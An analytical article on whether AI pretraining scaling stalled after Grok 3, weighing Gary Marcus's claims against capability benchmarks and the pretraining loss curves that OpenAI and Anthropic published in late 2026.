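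Mollick's evidence was Grok 3's lead on the Chatbot Arena and a handful of benchmarks. This is no better than Marcus's evidence for judging a scaling law that predicts loss. Neither man had said beforehand how many points a tenfold increase in compute should add, so Mollick could conclude that the law still held from much the same results that Marcus found underwhelming.

Some defenders of scaling replied that one step up in compute is too little to judge by. The best models of 2024 had used more compute than the original GPT-4, and on some estimates the models of early 2025 used only three to five times as much as those. Compute could in principle grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, which is five to seven steps of that size. Even if each step brought only a slight improvement, the total could be large. xAI may also have made Grok 3 smaller than the scaling law's optimum for its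 compute, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run, in which case it improved less than that compute allowed.

This is a fair objection to drawing a general conclusion from one model, but it applies equally to treating Grok 3 as proof that scaling works. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3's increase in compute was also larger than three- to fivefold. The argument also assumes that later increases will improve models as much as this one did, which Marcus doubted.

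### A poor return even if the law holds

Sceptics can also argue that even if pretraining improves models as the scaling law predicts, the improvement may cost more than it is worth. Marcus made a version of this point on launch night, when he wrote that OpenAI's protection from competitors kept shrinking, that price wars would continue, and that profits would remain elusive for everyone except Nvidia.

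Grok 3 was certainly expensive to train. In a later estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI priced an hour on one H100 at about $2. At that rate, Grok 3's reported 200 million hours would cost about $400 million. The hardware cost far more. Erdil estimated that a model costing $300 million to train requires a cluster costing $3 billion or more.

Rivals caught up quickly. DeepSeek updated its V3 model in March 2025, five weeks after Grok 3's launch. The new version scored 137.1 on Epoch AI's index, 2 points below Grok 3, with about a hundredth of the training compute. When xAI opened Grok 3 to outside developers in April, it ranked sixth of 102 models, according to Epoch AI's *Grok 3*. That ranking includes both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

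Grok 3 was overtaken quickly, but so were other leading models. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, and no later model has led it for much more than three months.

The technical claim concerns how much capability a given amount of compute adds, while the economic claim concerns whether that capability earns back its cost. Erdil's arithmetic shows how one claim can hold without the other. If efficiency doubles every 5 months, rivals can cancel a tenfold advantage in compute within 17 months, even if the extra compute improved the model exactly as much as the scaling law predicts. Quick imitation is therefore evidence about competition and the spread of methods, and it doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

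Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a trade-off between using chips for pretraining, later training and running models for customers, which for about a year did not favour pretraining. A company can sensibly spend less on pretraining because another use of its chips has become more worthwhile. Erdil gave other reasons for the slow growth in training spending since GPT-4: the same compute produces a better model later, and large clusters take time to finance and build. He considered the slow growth weak evidence of diminishing returns.

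The economic claim is stronger than the technical one, but xAI got more for its money than a short-lived lead. In about six months, it went from having a model outside the top tier to having one of the best. It had also expanded its cluster to 200,000 chips and was already preparing to train larger models on it, so the billions spent on hardware were not for Grok 3 alone.

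## What later models and measurements show about pretraining

The models released in the rest of 2025 seemed to support Marcus's claim. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses. OpenAI's stayed flat for a long stretch and then fell steeply.

### The models of 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large non-reasoning model it had called Orion, on 27 February 2025, ten days after the Grok 3 launch. The reception was modest, partly because cheaper models did as well or better. Epoch AI scored GPT-4.5 at 137.2 in the 2025 edition of its index, slightly below Grok 3's 138.7. The small reasoning model o3-mini, which OpenAI had released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 141.0. In April, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 137.4 at a small fraction of GPT-4.5's price.

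GPT-4.5 looks better when compared with its own predecessor, scoring 7.4 points more than the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. That gain is about the same as GPT-4's over GPT-3.5. Erdil had forecast that OpenAI's next base model would improve about as much as Grok 3 had over Grok 2. Grok 3 had gained 8.4 points, so he was nearly right on this measure. However, the uncertainty ranges of GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o overlap, so the true gain could be much smaller.

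Erdil also expected AI progress as a whole to speed up in 2025, and it did, but mostly for another reason, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that after the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. That length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He still saw no very large jumps, although by then several developers had trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

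Developers were meanwhile spending more of their compute on reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Grok 4 scored 8.7 points higher than Grok 3, about as large a gain as Grok 3 had made over Grok 2. Part of Grok 4's gain probably comes from comparing a reasoning model with Grok 3's non-reasoning mode. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August, than to train GPT-4.5.

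In a *New York Times* essay in September 2025, Marcus argued that GPT-5 had fallen short of the expectations OpenAI had raised, and that merely making AI bigger was a flawed strategy. GPT-5 is weak evidence for the second point. If OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, its results can't show what more compute would have done. The choice to use less compute would be equally consistent with diminishing returns and with a stall.

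### OpenAI publishes its losses

Nobody outside the companies could check Marcus's claim against the pretraining loss until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, plus one unreleased model. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should track pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety standards. He was not responding to Marcus.

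OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0.

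OpenAI measured every model on the same set of code from its own codebase, and kept that set out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 results. On their fit, which leaves out the unreleased model, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of 4 to 10 times.

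机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives individual loss values, along with capability scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. The third column below shows each loss as the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct token.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
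| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

GPT-4.5 came nine months after GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, that improvement would have taken more than a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 was about level with the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was therefore OpenAI's best predictor of code for the rest of 2025, even as people dismissed it as a disappointment.

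### Did GPT-4.5 miss the scaling law?

We can use these numbers to run a rough version of the test that Marcus never made. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4o, the exponent from 2020 implies a loss 11% lower, or about 0.81. The actual loss was 0.876, only 3% lower. Taken literally, this is a stall, because by the same exponent a 3% cut should have taken less than twice the compute.

The calculation is too crude to settle the matter. OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, so the factor of ten is an assumption. The 2020 exponent comes from much smaller models predicting text from the web, and could be quite different for OpenAI's private code. The 2020 formula also ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove, so it may predict too large a drop in loss.

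Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date, and this is the most important thing missing for judging a scaling law. A curve over time combines the effects of more compute, better data and better training methods. It can't show whether progress flattened because more compute failed to help or because OpenAI didn't add much compute. GPT-5's reduced compute suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the flat stretch.

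His title says that pretraining is "still" not plateauing, and he writes that he said the same in 2025. OpenAI's curve supports him for 2026. It supports him much less for the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when GPT-4.5 was the only clear improvement. A reader who saw only the points up to December 2025 could reasonably have called it a plateau.

However, the flat stretch could be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the data may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer makes each token 5% longer on average, a model that predicts the code as well as before will have about 5% higher loss per token, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. Here that would be an increase of about 0.045, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz also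 reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. He adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The LessWrong writer gw (2026) thinks most of the acceleration has an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw regards as common knowledge, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used the large stock of chips it had built up in the meantime for several bigger training runs. gw estimates that five or six months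 passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for this, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the shape of the curve well. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model in the series, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, although a company would probably write that about any major release.

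If gw is right, Marcus had noticed a real problem in February 2025, because OpenAI was struggling to get more out of pretraining and continued to struggle for about another year. But he mistook the problem for a limit of the approach. The fastest improvement in pretraining loss in OpenAI's published data came less than a year after he wrote, in April 2025, that scaling had run out.

Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Some people explain a similar acceleration in Anthropic's capability scores this way, crediting coding agents. nostalgebraist (2024) objected to this in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The objection was that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled once, in late 2025, just as OpenAI's had in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic may just have started large-scale reinforcement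 learning later than OpenAI. This objection is about capability, not loss, so it doesn't rule out that AI helped OpenAI's researchers improve pretraining in 2026.

Better training data could also explain a good part of the fall. To test how much data has mattered in the past, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one published training recipe and one public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). The earliest text collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later ones were far larger and much more carefully filtered. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

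At 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth 12.0 times the compute, and better recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth about 44 times the compute. A developer could therefore have improved its models a great deal over those six years without increasing scale.

However, the experiment was tiny. Grok 3 used 35 million times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also argue that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure. They say the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if AI-written text turns out to be a poor substitute for new human text, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

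OpenAI's curve tracks loss on the company's own codebase, which is a narrow test of how well a model predicts text in general. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, that loss would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose.

How far better data counts against Marcus depends on which of his definitions of scaling one uses. His November 2024 definition excluded only fundamental changes to the architecture, so training on cleaner text would still count as scaling. His February 2025 definition was narrower and covered only adding data and parameters. Under that definition, better filtering is a change of method, and pure scaling might explain little of the fall in 2026.

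### Capability can rise while the loss stays flat

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. o3 also benefits from test-time compute. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It still scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining helped, but reinforcement learning helped more than twice as much.

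Progress in AI during 2025 therefore doesn't show that pretraining was still improving. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Marcus made a similar point in *Fortune* about the turn to test-time compute.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much progress comes from outside pretraining. With the base model's loss held constant, their scores on the Epoch index rose an estimated 52% as fast as the best open models were improving overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on web text. If the result also holds for closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, better pretraining has accompanied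 about half of recent progress.

Loss and capability are still only loosely related in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. Under this hypothesis, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely moves, and the capability of OpenAI's models has depended on lower loss and on this skill to different degrees over time. That would explain why scores rose quickly when the loss was flat and didn't speed up further once the loss started to fall.

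### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic answered OpenAI on 4 December 2026 with a loss curve of its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented it. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. 机器之心 lists these values, with scores from the same Anthropic index as before:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
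| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic used different test text, so its loss figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the trends can be, at least roughly. Anthropic's loss fell by 11% between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while OpenAI's hardly moved. Anthropic's then stayed level until Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a week after Grok 3, and was falling again by 2026. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling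 more steadily beforehand. OpenAI's long plateau therefore looks more like one company's difficulty than a limit that every developer had reached.

The three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 show the same pattern as GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were practically identical, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan's objection to using loss as a safety limit follows from cases like these. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is the stronger model.

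Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and the second author of the 2020 paper, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often much less. Even 10²⁶ is under a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. Kaplan explained that algorithms had improved so fast that a model's total training compute is now a much worse indicator of its capability than its loss is.

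This counts against both Marcus and the people who saw Grok 3 as a success for scaling. Pretraining kept improving after Grok 3, so it had not stalled permanently. But Anthropic achieved much of the improvement with better methods rather than ever larger training runs, and Marcus had never counted better methods as pure scaling. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

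### xAI after Grok 3

xAI did not turn its early lead in compute into a lasting lead in capability. Grok 4 came close in July 2025, with 147.4 points on Epoch AI's index against 148.7 for OpenAI's o3-pro, a gap well within the margin of error. GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later.

In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. On 10 November Musk said that the then-unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the *International Business Times UK* reported. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. By then Anthropic already had a better public model, Fable 5.2, which scored 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index.
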